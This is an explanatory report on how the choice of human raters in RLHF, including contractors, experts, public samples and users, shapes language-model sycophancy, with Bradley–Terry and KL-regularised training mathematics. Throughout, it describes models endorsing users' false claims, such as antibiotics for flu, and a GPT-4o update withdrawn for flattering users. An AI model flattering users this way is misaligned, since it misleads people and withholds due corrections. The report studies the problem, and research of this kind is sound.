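# Whose preferences should train a language model, and how the choice of raters affects sycophancy

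## How raters' choices train a model

A language model is a program that produces text. Companies that build chatbots on language models train them partly on people's judgements of which answers are better, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who judge the answers are called raters, annotators or labellers. The resulting models are recurrently sycophantic, which means they endorse a user's claim, wish or self-assessment when the context calls for correction or doubt. Researchers disagree about how much of this sycophancy comes from the raters and whether different raters would reduce it.

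Suppose a user writes that she has the flu and will take antibiotics left over from last winter, because they always clear it up. The model produces two answers. One warmly endorses the plan and wishes her a quick recovery. The other explains that antibiotics won't help because they act on bacteria, and a virus causes flu. A rater reads both and chooses the one they think is better. This choice between two answers to the same prompt is called a preference comparison, and a training dataset contains tens of thousands of them or more.

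### From a click to a score

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early paper from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had paid workers hold open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn, workers saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. They could also mark how strongly they preferred it. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, however strong the preference.

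These records train a second model, the reward model, which learns to give any answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, its chance is 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them.

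Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose the model scores the flu answer with the correction 1 point above the endorsement, which means it predicts that 73% of raters will choose the correction. If the next rater picks the endorsement, the update narrows the gap with a push of 0.73. A vote for the correction would widen the gap with a push of only 0.27, because surprising choices move the scores more. With enough votes on this pair, the gap would settle where the predicted share matches the real one. If 73 in 100 raters preferred the endorsement, it would end up about 1 point ahead even if it were wrong, because an answer's accuracy affects the scores only through the raters' choices.

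A reward model can predict raters' choices well and still give false answers high scores. Bai and colleagues found that the scores of models trained only on helpfulness data closely matched how often raters chose each answer. Yet their reward models scored a fluent but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections far above a plain admission of ignorance. The researchers wrote both answers themselves, and the unfamiliar style may explain part of the failure. Lambert adds in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that a chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, so both may be false.

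In the last stage the chatbot itself changes. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the aim as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the model as it stood before this stage. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for drift: the KL divergence measures how far the new model's spread of answers has moved from the old one's. A larger $\beta$ makes drift cheaper and the pursuit of reward more aggressive. Developers can also skip the extra training, draw several answers from the old model and show the user the one with the highest score. By either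 route, a lean towards agreement that many raters share can reach the finished chatbot.

### What counts as sycophancy

If the user had written that antibiotics do nothing for flu, a good answer would have agreed with her, so a useful definition of sycophancy can't count all agreement as a failure. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test with three necessary conditions. The user must give a cue, such as a belief or a flattering view of herself; the answer must move towards that cue, either openly or by leaving a false premise unchallenged; and the move must make the answer less accurate, weaken its scrutiny or leave out a correction that was due. An answer that sympathises with the user's fever and then corrects her plan isn't sycophantic, because it fails the third condition, but one that explains how to space out the tablets probably is, even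 if it never calls the plan good. The third condition takes judgement to apply, and Li and colleagues have so far tried their scheme on only 48 items.

Many tests count how often a model switches its answer after the user objects, but *BASIL* (2025) points out that the objection may contain evidence that justifies the switch. If the user adds that a doctor has found bacterial pneumonia on top of the flu, a move towards antibiotics is sensible. Tests also need to avoid counting errors caused by ignorance as sycophancy, so *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) looks only at questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt is neutral.

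Researchers distinguish several forms of sycophancy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) defines factual sycophancy as accepting a user's verifiably wrong claim instead of correcting it, and opinion sycophancy as endorsing the user's opinion as the model's own instead of staying neutral. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) summarizes earlier work that defines social sycophancy as excessively preserving the image a user wants to have of herself. An example would be assuring someone who has described a quarrel that she behaved perfectly. These differences matter for the choice of raters because a rater can look up whether antibiotics cure flu, but not who was at fault in a quarrel.

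### Who the raters are

Bai and colleagues used crowdworkers, people who take small paid tasks online, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They decided which workers to keep based on the quality of their writing and did not filter them on the quality of their choices. At an early stage, about 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 115 people rated for the project, and 28 of them supplied most of the comparisons. When Anthropic's researchers judged a sample of the same pairs, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

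Other raters are contractors whom data vendors hire for AI companies. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, a campaign group, draws on a 2025 survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and about 46% said they were given tasks they weren't adequately trained for at least several times a week. The union recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, and the sample includes content moderators and people who rate search results, so these figures describe data work in general better than they describe preference rating.

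Specialists cost far more. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, which supply lawyers, bankers and programmers to AI companies at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how to assess legal work, a vendor paid most of the legal specialists between $100 and $150 an hour, while others came from law firms and worked pro bono. The largest recent public example is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which drew on more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. It required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming ones. But projects don't always use the expertise they recruit. One rater with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a project had recruited experts in biology and then given them the same tasks as everybody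 else.

Ordinary users also rate answers when they click a thumb up or down, or choose between two answers that a chatbot shows side by side. Lambert notes that some companies train on these clicks, while others only use them to monitor their products. These users are judging answers to prompts they wrote themselves, which is called author-coupled rating. In the flu case, the woman with the leftover tablets would be choosing between an answer that praises her plan and one that corrects it. Paid raters can be in the same position. Bai and colleagues' workers wrote their own prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues gave their raters prompts from collections of other people's chatbot conversations. Lambert lists as an open question, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, whether different people should write the prompts and judge the answers to avoid sycophancy.

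In some datasets, another language model judges the responses instead of people. UltraFeedback and Nectar, both from 2023, took their preferences from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues object that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. Human raters still influence such datasets indirectly, because an AI judge's developers have usually trained it on human preferences.

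### What a rating task asks

In most tasks, raters choose the better response, and sometimes they also say how much better it is. Wang and colleagues' raters used a six-step scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to the same judgment for Response 2, or declared neither response valid. They then justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. Three to five people rated each pair. The researchers kept the three ratings closest to one another and discarded the pair if even those differed widely.

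How long raters take depends mostly on how much they have to read. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged 100 items from each of two datasets and averaged just under a minute per item, excluding long pauses. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports about seven minutes (419 seconds) for deliberately hard questions with long answers. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had raters compare whole research reports, advised them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, and flagged any comparison that took under three.

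Those are research projects, whose organisers had reason to want careful reading. Commercial raters can have less time. A former worker on the Outlier platform told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about having five minutes to read, grade and comment on essay-length texts. Among respondents whose job set target times, more than half thought the targets were often too short for accurate work.

Rules on looking things up differ just as much. Wang and colleagues encouraged their raters to search the web and forbade them to use language models. Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers whose web links didn't work. In its guidelines for Bard, its earlier chatbot, Google asked raters in some cases to rely on what they knew or a quick search, and added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One training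 example concerned the dosage of a blood-pressure drug, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

Practice also varies on what raters should do when a question is beyond their expertise. *JudgmentBench* let lawyers skip anything outside their practice area. In December 2024, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google told contractors who evaluate its Gemini model to stop skipping specialised prompts, and instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. If so, the episode is useful evidence of how Google evaluates Gemini, but much weaker evidence of how it trains the model.

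Companies disclose little about how they currently train their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose, including the instructions they give to data workers. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of that drop may come from new criteria and new companies in the sample, but Meta, Mistral and OpenAI each fell by at least 14 points. Training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected them, and that nobody outside the companies knows how they divide the work between people and AI judges for their latest models. Outsiders can't tell whether a leading company would send the flu comparison to a nurse, a freelance writer or another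 model.

### Three ways in which raters differ

The rater who picked the endorsement may herself believe that antibiotics cure flu. She may have known that they don't but, short of time, read only the friendly opening lines. Or she may have read every word, known the claim was false, and still felt that a good assistant backs people up. The dataset records the same click in all three cases, so it doesn't show whether her choice came from a lack of knowledge, a lack of attention or a readiness to agree.

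They call for different remedies. Using a nurse as the rater, or letting raters search the web, would fix the first. More time would fix the second but not the third. They can also affect the scores differently. Suppose attentive raters choose the correcting flu answer 90% of the time, which puts it 2.2 points ahead under the Bradley–Terry formula. If half of all clicks then become coin tosses, its share falls to 70% and its lead to about 0.85. Such careless clicking weakens the signal without reversing it, while a shared taste for agreement pushes every score the same way and does not average out. Real inattention is seldom this random, since a hurried reader may judge by tone. Survey researchers have studied such shortcuts under the name "satisficing" and the habit of agreeing under the name "acquiescence".

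Researchers can observe what raters pay attention to without knowing whether they chose correctly. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked which words raters' cursors passed over, and for how long, on 1,000 pairs from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data. Hiring a different kind of rater tends to change several things at once. A specialist paid $150 an hour differs from a contractor paid $15 in knowledge, pay and quite possibly the time allowed for each task, so a gap between their ratings would not by itself show which of these caused it.

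## Four answers to who should rate

A developer could send the flu comparison to a contractor who has studied the company's guidelines, to a nurse, to a random sample of the public, or to the woman with the leftover tablets. The right choice depends on what the ratings are for, which developers rarely spell out. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three jobs a rater might do: extend the developer's judgement to more cases, give evidence about some fact, or exercise authority on the public's behalf. Developers who ask users to pick between two answers rely on a fourth idea, that whoever asked the question should judge the reply.

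### Raters as stand-ins for the developer

A company that releases a chatbot is responsible for what the chatbot writes. Its staff have views on how to reply to the flu message, but they can't read tens of thousands of pairs themselves, so they hire people to choose as they would. If a rater chooses differently than the staff would have, that counts as a mistake, and they may overrule her. Coyne gives two arguments for this arrangement. First, how their models talk to people affects developers' reputations, and developers may also have an interest in free expression. Second, when raters only carry out the developer's judgement, the developer remains responsible for any harm.

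OpenAI worked roughly like this on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors from the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a test in which they flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers by quality, and the researchers compared the results with their own. The researchers also graded the candidates' replies to delicate prompts from 1 to 7, and asked for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. They looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgments and a grade of 6, but treated both as soft limits. The researchers wrote the instructions for the contractors they hired, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and kept the team small so that it was easier to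 stay in contact.

The researchers acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They also named other influences, including the contractors' tastes and the customers whose prompts they used. OpenAI employees were the first people on the waiting list for access, which tilted the customer base towards the company's own networks. The researchers did not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences.

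Coyne expects a pool chosen for agreement with the designers to lean towards people who resemble them, but it isn't obvious that this one did. Of the 19 contractors who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The screening doesn't seem to have produced an unusually uniform group either, since the screened contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a second group that hadn't been screened agreed about 77%. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the contractors and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the choices of the contractors left out of training 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for those included, so within this pool it hardly mattered whose choices were used for training. But all the contractors came from the same vendors, and a nurse or a random member of the public might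 have chosen quite differently.

The instructions may have mattered more than who the raters were. While collecting training data, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness, but they reversed that order for the final evaluations. Under the evaluation guidelines, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good answer points out that the premise is false. Yet when someone asked the finished model why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories before adding that no hard evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that too few training prompts had contained false premises, and that the model hedged too much because they had told raters to reward humility. They confirmed neither explanation, but if the one about hedging is right, the raters caused the problem by correctly following the developer's instructions.

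Stand-ins can also fail to choose as the developer would. For an earlier project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) gave Scale AI's raters instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had judged themselves. When choosing among four texts, researchers and raters still agreed only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Ziegler and colleagues warned against using the same raters to train and evaluate a model, because a high score would show that the model had learned to satisfy those raters, including their quirks, but might be a poor measure of what the researchers cared about.

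### Raters as witnesses

Whether antibiotics cure flu doesn't depend on what a company prefers. If raters are witnesses, a rating is evidence about the right answer, and how reliable it is depends on how the rater would know. On this view, a developer has a reason to change the model if a nurse disagrees with the company's answer about flu, and Coyne argues that ignoring such evidence would be irrational.

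Developers can look for good evidence from knowledgeable raters or from many raters. The case for using many raters goes back to Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If three people judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time, and larger groups do better still. But if a popular misconception leaves each of them right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, and adding people makes it worse. The argument also assumes that raters make their errors independently, but raters who all like a friendly opening line will tend to go wrong on the same pairs of responses.

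Bai and colleagues at Anthropic relied more on the number of workers than on their credentials, though the group was small at first. They let workers decide what "helpful" meant, and hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. They picked workers by their writing because they guessed that good writers would also judge answers well. Coyne reads this as a test of a witness's competence. If so, it is a loose test, because people can write well and still believe that antibiotics cure flu.

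Developers who hire specialist raters apply the same reasoning more directly. *Free user votes replace paid raters*, by the market-research firm Sacra, reports that Mercor also supplies doctors and people with doctorates, and puts the rate for their evaluation work at $50 to $100 an hour, below Bianet's figure for the best paid. Lambert writes that developers have to book raters for mathematics or programming weeks ahead, and puts a smaller contract for preference data at around half a million dollars. This shows that developers want specialists, but not how many preference comparisons the specialists judge, since "evaluation work" can also mean writing test questions or grading finished models.

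Developers don't need human raters for some questions. A program can check a sum, or whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter G, so a developer can mark the correct answer as preferred without asking anyone. Lambert describes preference data made this way. Bai and colleagues thought other techniques might teach honesty better than human feedback alone, since many sources of truth don't rest on human judgement. Advice to a feverish stranger is harder to check by program, and when someone wants to hear that she behaved perfectly in a quarrel, there may be no fact to check.

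### Raters as representatives of the public

People disagree about abortion, religion and how frank a chatbot should be, and a company's staff have no special insight that settles such questions. Supporters of representative raters argue that the people affected by a model's answers should have a say in them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes taking part as a matter of justice, and adds that people know things about their own communities that a developer doesn't.

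PRISM recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific. The samples from Britain and the United States roughly matched census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 national studies, with quotas to stop the countries with the most online workers from dominating. They asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Participants rated replies from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what counts as a good reply, because they wanted to learn what the participants themselves valued.

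Kirk and colleagues then tested how much the choice of raters mattered by letting groups of participants pick a favourite from 21 models and measuring how much everybody else liked the winner. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that suited the population badly, and in the American sample all-male groups chose worse for the population than representative ones. A group of 100 white Americans did better on average than a representative 100, but its choices were worse for non-white participants. When people compared up to four models, even the most popular one was their top choice only 45% of the time. The experiment shows that the choice of raters can change which model wins, but because the groups chose among finished models, it doesn't show how strongly a group's preferences would shape a model trained on them.

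A representative sample can still prefer answers that harm its members. Kirk and colleagues note that people may do this because they are short-sighted or lack information, and ask whether "legitimate" feedback has limits. What people say they want may also differ from what they choose. Before the conversations, participants rated factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness as very important, with averages between 86 and 89 out of 100, but these ratings were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing particular replies, perhaps because of how the task was built. Someone who says she wants facts may still click on the friendly flu answer, though PRISM didn't test this.

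Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made more than 233,000 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. A data vendor hired them at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. They completed training and attention tests, and reviewers audited their written explanations. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so researchers can see how their opinions differ. The researchers balanced part of the pool on age, gender and ethnicity but avoided calling it representative because they had not matched it on education or region.

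They also found a problem that recruiting different raters can't solve. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, respondents' values varied widely, while the English replies of 21 models expressed a narrow range of values and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When the researchers drew four replies from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, on average. Asking the model to write four replies with diverse values in one go raised this to 60%. Models fine-tuned on the more varied replies beat their originals about 70 to 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for models fine-tuned on ordinary replies. A language model supplied both the training labels and the final judgments, so the experiment tested the effect of the available replies, not of human raters. The result should still apply to correcting users, because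 no rater can reward a correction if both replies to the flu message endorse the tablets.

Another way to involve the public is to ask for rules instead of ratings. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model compares answers by applying written principles, which the developers normally choose. Coyne explains that in a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, the principles are chosen by an outside group whose claim to choose them rests on being representative or on some similar source of legitimacy. Members could vote for a rule like "correct medical mistakes gently" without knowing anything about antibiotics. The model applying the rule would have to supply that knowledge, and its comparisons could also reflect any leanings it had picked up in training.

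### Users as judges of their own answers

A hired rater has to guess what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors, who saw only the prompt, might misread the intention behind it. A programmer knows better than any contractor, nurse or sample of the public whether she wants a quick fix or a lesson. Arena, which runs the best-known site for comparing chatbots, says the best evaluations reflect "real-world diversity and lived experience, not just expert opinion".

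The site began in 2023 as a university project called Chatbot Arena. Visitors type whatever they like, read replies from two models and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". They see the models' names only after voting. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose comparisons over scores because they saw no way to get so many strangers to grade by the same standard. They turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which here scores each chatbot instead of each answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) put the total at over 3 million votes. By June 2026 the company was reporting 82 million, according to Sacra's *Free Layer Powers Arena's Commercial Engine*.

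To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues took a random sample of 160 contests between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models, and had Berkeley graduate students judge them again without knowing which model was which. The students spent three to five minutes on each contest and checked facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters between 73% and 83% of the time, and with each other 79% or 90% of the time, depending on the weaker model. The researchers attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. They call the students experts, but the students differed from the voters in having time, instructions and a search engine, and not necessarily in knowing the subject, so the check tests the effect of care more than that of expertise.

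Users' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, and it rose among both returning and new voters. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. People had become harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which model was better. A thumbs up or down also rates an answer without comparing it with another, so a developer who pools these ratings from different years may be mixing different standards.

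Chatbot users' choices may feed directly into training. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce a ChatGPT screen that offers a user a choice of two responses, and presume that OpenAI will train a reward model on the result. Lambert says more definitely that the makers of image generators such as Midjourney train on the pictures users select. Votes on public sites can matter even if nobody trains on them. LMArena, as the company was then called, wrote that developers test unreleased models on its site under code names to learn which to release.

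The people who vote on chatbot answers aren't a cross-section of the people who use chatbots. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. On some newer platforms, having unrepresentative voters may be an advantage. *DSArena* (2026), which collects votes on data analysis, describes earlier platforms that show programmers comparisons inside the software they work in, or that ask for votes on answers to scientific questions. A programmer who votes this way knows what she asked for and, unlike the woman with the flu, may also know whether the answer is sound. Users who rate answers to their own messages are judging how the model treated them. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users after being trained partly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

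### What each job asks of the raters

Coyne argues that much of the design follows from what a developer decides raters are for. The table lists the consequences, with the questions adapted to the flu example. Evidence has two rows because raters can give evidence about a fact about the world or about what their community thinks.

| Raters' job | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check | How to combine |
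|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgement | People who choose as the developer would | Which reply fits our guidelines better? | Against the developer's own labels, and against one another | Majority; dissent is noise |
| Give evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Given what you know, which reply is accurate? | Against one another | Majority |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | Which reply would most people here accept? | Not by agreement | Keep the share behind each reply |
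| Exercise authority for the public | A random, representative sample | Speaking for the public, which reply should the chatbot give? | Not by agreement | Whatever is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

The last two rows both call for a sample of the public, but a developer should treat the results differently. A poll showing that 60% of people dislike blunt corrections is evidence about the public, and the developer can decide how to respond. If the same people have authority, their vote is a reason to act even if the developer thinks they are wrong. Coyne doesn't think people gain this authority just by being hired to rate. In his view, the raters must be a random or representative group, and the developer must consent to be bound by their decisions. He argues that a developer who pays the raters and writes their instructions can still meet the second condition, much as governments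 set up independent agencies and then let them make their own decisions.

Some combinations are self-defeating. A developer can't claim that raters speak for the public while removing those who disagree with its staff, because the claim depends on the raters' independence. Raters also can't be expected to follow both company policy and the facts when the two conflict. Coyne allows one exception. If the developer wants the model to be right about medicine, a rater who faithfully stands in for the developer should defer to medical fact, and the developer should hire accordingly. InstructGPT's researchers did something similar when they told contractors, as a general rule, to skip questions beyond their expertise. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because jurors are ordinary citizens drawn at random.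 But a rater who must both seek the truth and speak for her constituents may find that these duties conflict.

Coyne's principle is more convincing than the examples of incoherence in real projects. Coyne faults OpenAI for screening contractors on agreement with researchers while also asking how well they could recognise speech that offends various groups. But Ouyang and colleagues say they wanted raters who were sensitive to different groups' preferences, so the exception for developers who care about something beyond their own opinions seems to apply to OpenAI. Coyne also says Anthropic weakened its workers' independent judgement by discussing hard cases with them on Slack, a workplace chat service. But Bai and colleagues describe that channel as a way to make sure pay was fair and to hear about problems.

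Vague instructions deserve more criticism. If raters are told only to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one may judge the flu pair by company policy, another by her own medical knowledge and a third by her neighbours' sense of good manners. The reward model then learns from ratings based on different standards. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters agree so little. Vague instructions also make it easier for a company to shift blame, because it can advertise that experts or the public shaped its model while keeping the real decisions for itself.

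Coyne's remedy is to split the task into parts and collect ratings for each part separately. The developer would settle the tone of the flu reply, and people with medical knowledge would judge its accuracy. Representatives of the public would decide whether a chatbot should take a stand on a politically disputed matter. Coyne concedes that this leaves the problem of combining the ratings. Somebody has to decide how much warmth can make up for how much error, and in the flu case that trade-off separates a sycophantic model from a tactful one.

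Users don't fit neatly into this scheme. The woman's click is excellent evidence of whether the reply gave her what she wanted, but poor evidence of whether the tablets will work. She isn't standing in for the developer, who did not choose her and gave her no guidelines. She doesn't represent anyone else either, because she came of her own accord. But the scheme leaves out one claim she does have. The answer is addressed to her, and people are normally entitled to decide how others speak to them about their own affairs. That claim is strongest if her choices shape only the answers she gets. Once her click helps train a model that everyone uses, she also helps decide what other people with the flu will read, and they never agreed to that. Letting users judge is therefore easiest to defend when each user gets a personalised model, but that is also where other people's ratings would do the least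 to counteract a user's taste for agreement.

PRISM shows how the categories can overlap. It recruited participants to represent populations, but they wrote their own prompts and so were also judging as users. If they favoured agreeable answers, a reader of the data couldn't easily tell whether they had a considered view about how chatbots should behave or just enjoyed being told they were right.

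### Where the views part

The choice of raters matters for sycophancy only if raters are a large part of its cause. If sycophancy comes mainly from the pretraining text, replacing contractors with nurses will do little to reduce it. If it comes from the ratings, the remedy depends on one's view of who should rate. A developer who uses raters as stand-ins would rewrite the guidelines to reward correction, and one who uses them as witnesses would look for better-informed people. Someone who wants the public to decide has a harder problem, because a representative sample might knowingly prefer gentle agreement. Coyne asks whether a mismatch between the raters' job and the design of the task might explain some sycophancy, but leaves the question open.

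The case for witnesses depends on experts judging better in practice. Knowing more doesn't guarantee that they will, since a nurse can be as hurried or as keen to comfort as anyone else. A layperson who spends five minutes with a search engine might judge as well as an expert.

The views also disagree on how to read a split vote. Suppose 73 of 100 raters pick the endorsement and 27 pick the correction. A developer who wants evidence about influenza should treat the 73 as mistaken and find out why they erred. If the raters are there to speak for the public, the split itself is the result, and discarding either side would falsify it. Both developers might still train on the same hundred votes with the same formula. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average preference is always the right target, and suggested giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text affects that group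 most.

Even if experts judge better, showing that they should decide takes a further argument. The nurse's training is a good reason to believe her about antibiotics, but it much less clearly entitles her to decide how bluntly a chatbot should speak to everyone who is ill.

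## How a rater pool's leaning reaches the model

Raters affect a chatbot in two steps. Their choices set the reward model's scores, and training then uses those scores to change how often the chatbot gives each kind of answer. Shapira and colleagues worked out the mathematics of both steps. Their results can be used to calculate, under idealised assumptions, whether training on a rater pool's typical choices will make the chatbot more sycophantic.

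### From scores to answers

Before preference training, the model (the base model from here on) replies to the flu message with some mixture of agreeing answers, which endorse the tablets, and correcting ones. Training seeks the highest average score after subtracting the penalty for drift, and this problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

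Training multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, which grows with the answer's score $r$. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Suppose the base model endorses the tablets in 40% of its replies, and every agreeing answer scores half a point more than every correcting one. With $\beta = 2$, training multiplies the ratio of agreeing to correcting answers by $e^1$, or 2.7. The ratio rises from 40:60 to about 109:60, so the trained model endorses the tablets 64% of the time.

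Real agreeing answers don't all get the same score, so Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. Let $p$ be the share of the base model's answers that agree, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average weights of its agreeing and correcting answers. Then

$$\text{new share} - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

The numerator is the covariance, across the base model's answers, between an answer's weight and whether it agrees with the user. Sycophancy rises if that covariance is positive and falls if it is negative.

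The factor $p(1-p)$ means that the same scores can change one model much more than another. If a base model endorses the tablets only once in 1,000 replies, the factor of 2.7 raises that to about three in 1,000. Raters who prefer agreement therefore do the most damage where the base model is about equally likely to agree or disagree. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines the case of two possible answers. The trained model reproduces the raters' split if $\beta = 1$ and the base model was equally likely to give either answer, but in general it does not. With no penalty for drifting from the base model, a 51–49 split among raters produces a model that always gives the majority's answer.

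When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so training changes the share of agreeing answers by about $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the reward gap. The reward gap is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. Light training therefore makes the model more sycophantic if the gap is positive and less so if it is negative.

Heavier training can reverse the direction, because the weights grow exponentially and a few very high scores come to dominate. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample, illustrated here with hypothetical numbers. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 95% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 5% score 5. The averages are 1 and 0.25, so the gap favours agreement. Starting from 40%, the trained model agrees 41% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ but only 18% at $\beta = 1$. A few very high-scoring endorsements could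 likewise increase agreement even when the average gap favours correction.

When developers skip the extra training and instead pick the highest-scoring of several answers, only the ranking of the scores matters. If every agreeing answer scored even slightly higher than every correcting one, picking the best of four would raise agreement from 40% to 87%, because the user would see a correction only when all four answers were corrections. In practice, the scores of agreeing and correcting answers overlap. More generally, Shapira and colleagues show that selection raises sycophancy when agreeing answers are overrepresented near the top of the ranking, and that the very top matters more as the developer draws more answers.

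### From choices to scores

For the first step, Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give every answer its own score. Their simplest result also assumes that the pool's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The fitted scores then reproduce the raters' split on every pair. The first answer's score minus the second's equals the log-odds of the choice, which is the logarithm of the ratio of raters who prefer the first answer to raters who prefer the second. This difference is 0 for an even split and negative when most raters prefer the second answer.

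To find the reward gap, pair each agreeing answer $y_1$ with each correcting answer $y_0$, take the log-odds by which raters prefer the agreeing one, and average over the pairs in proportion to how often the base model produces such answers:

$$\text{reward gap} = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)}\right]$$

If the average is positive, the reward model favours agreement, and light training amplifies that leaning. The leaning is toward the user's view, whichever side of a debate the user is on. Raters who like to see people affirmed may prefer a reply that praises a tax cut when the user supports it and one that condemns it when the user opposes it. Shapira and colleagues point out that collecting equal numbers of prompts from both camps wouldn't remove the leaning.

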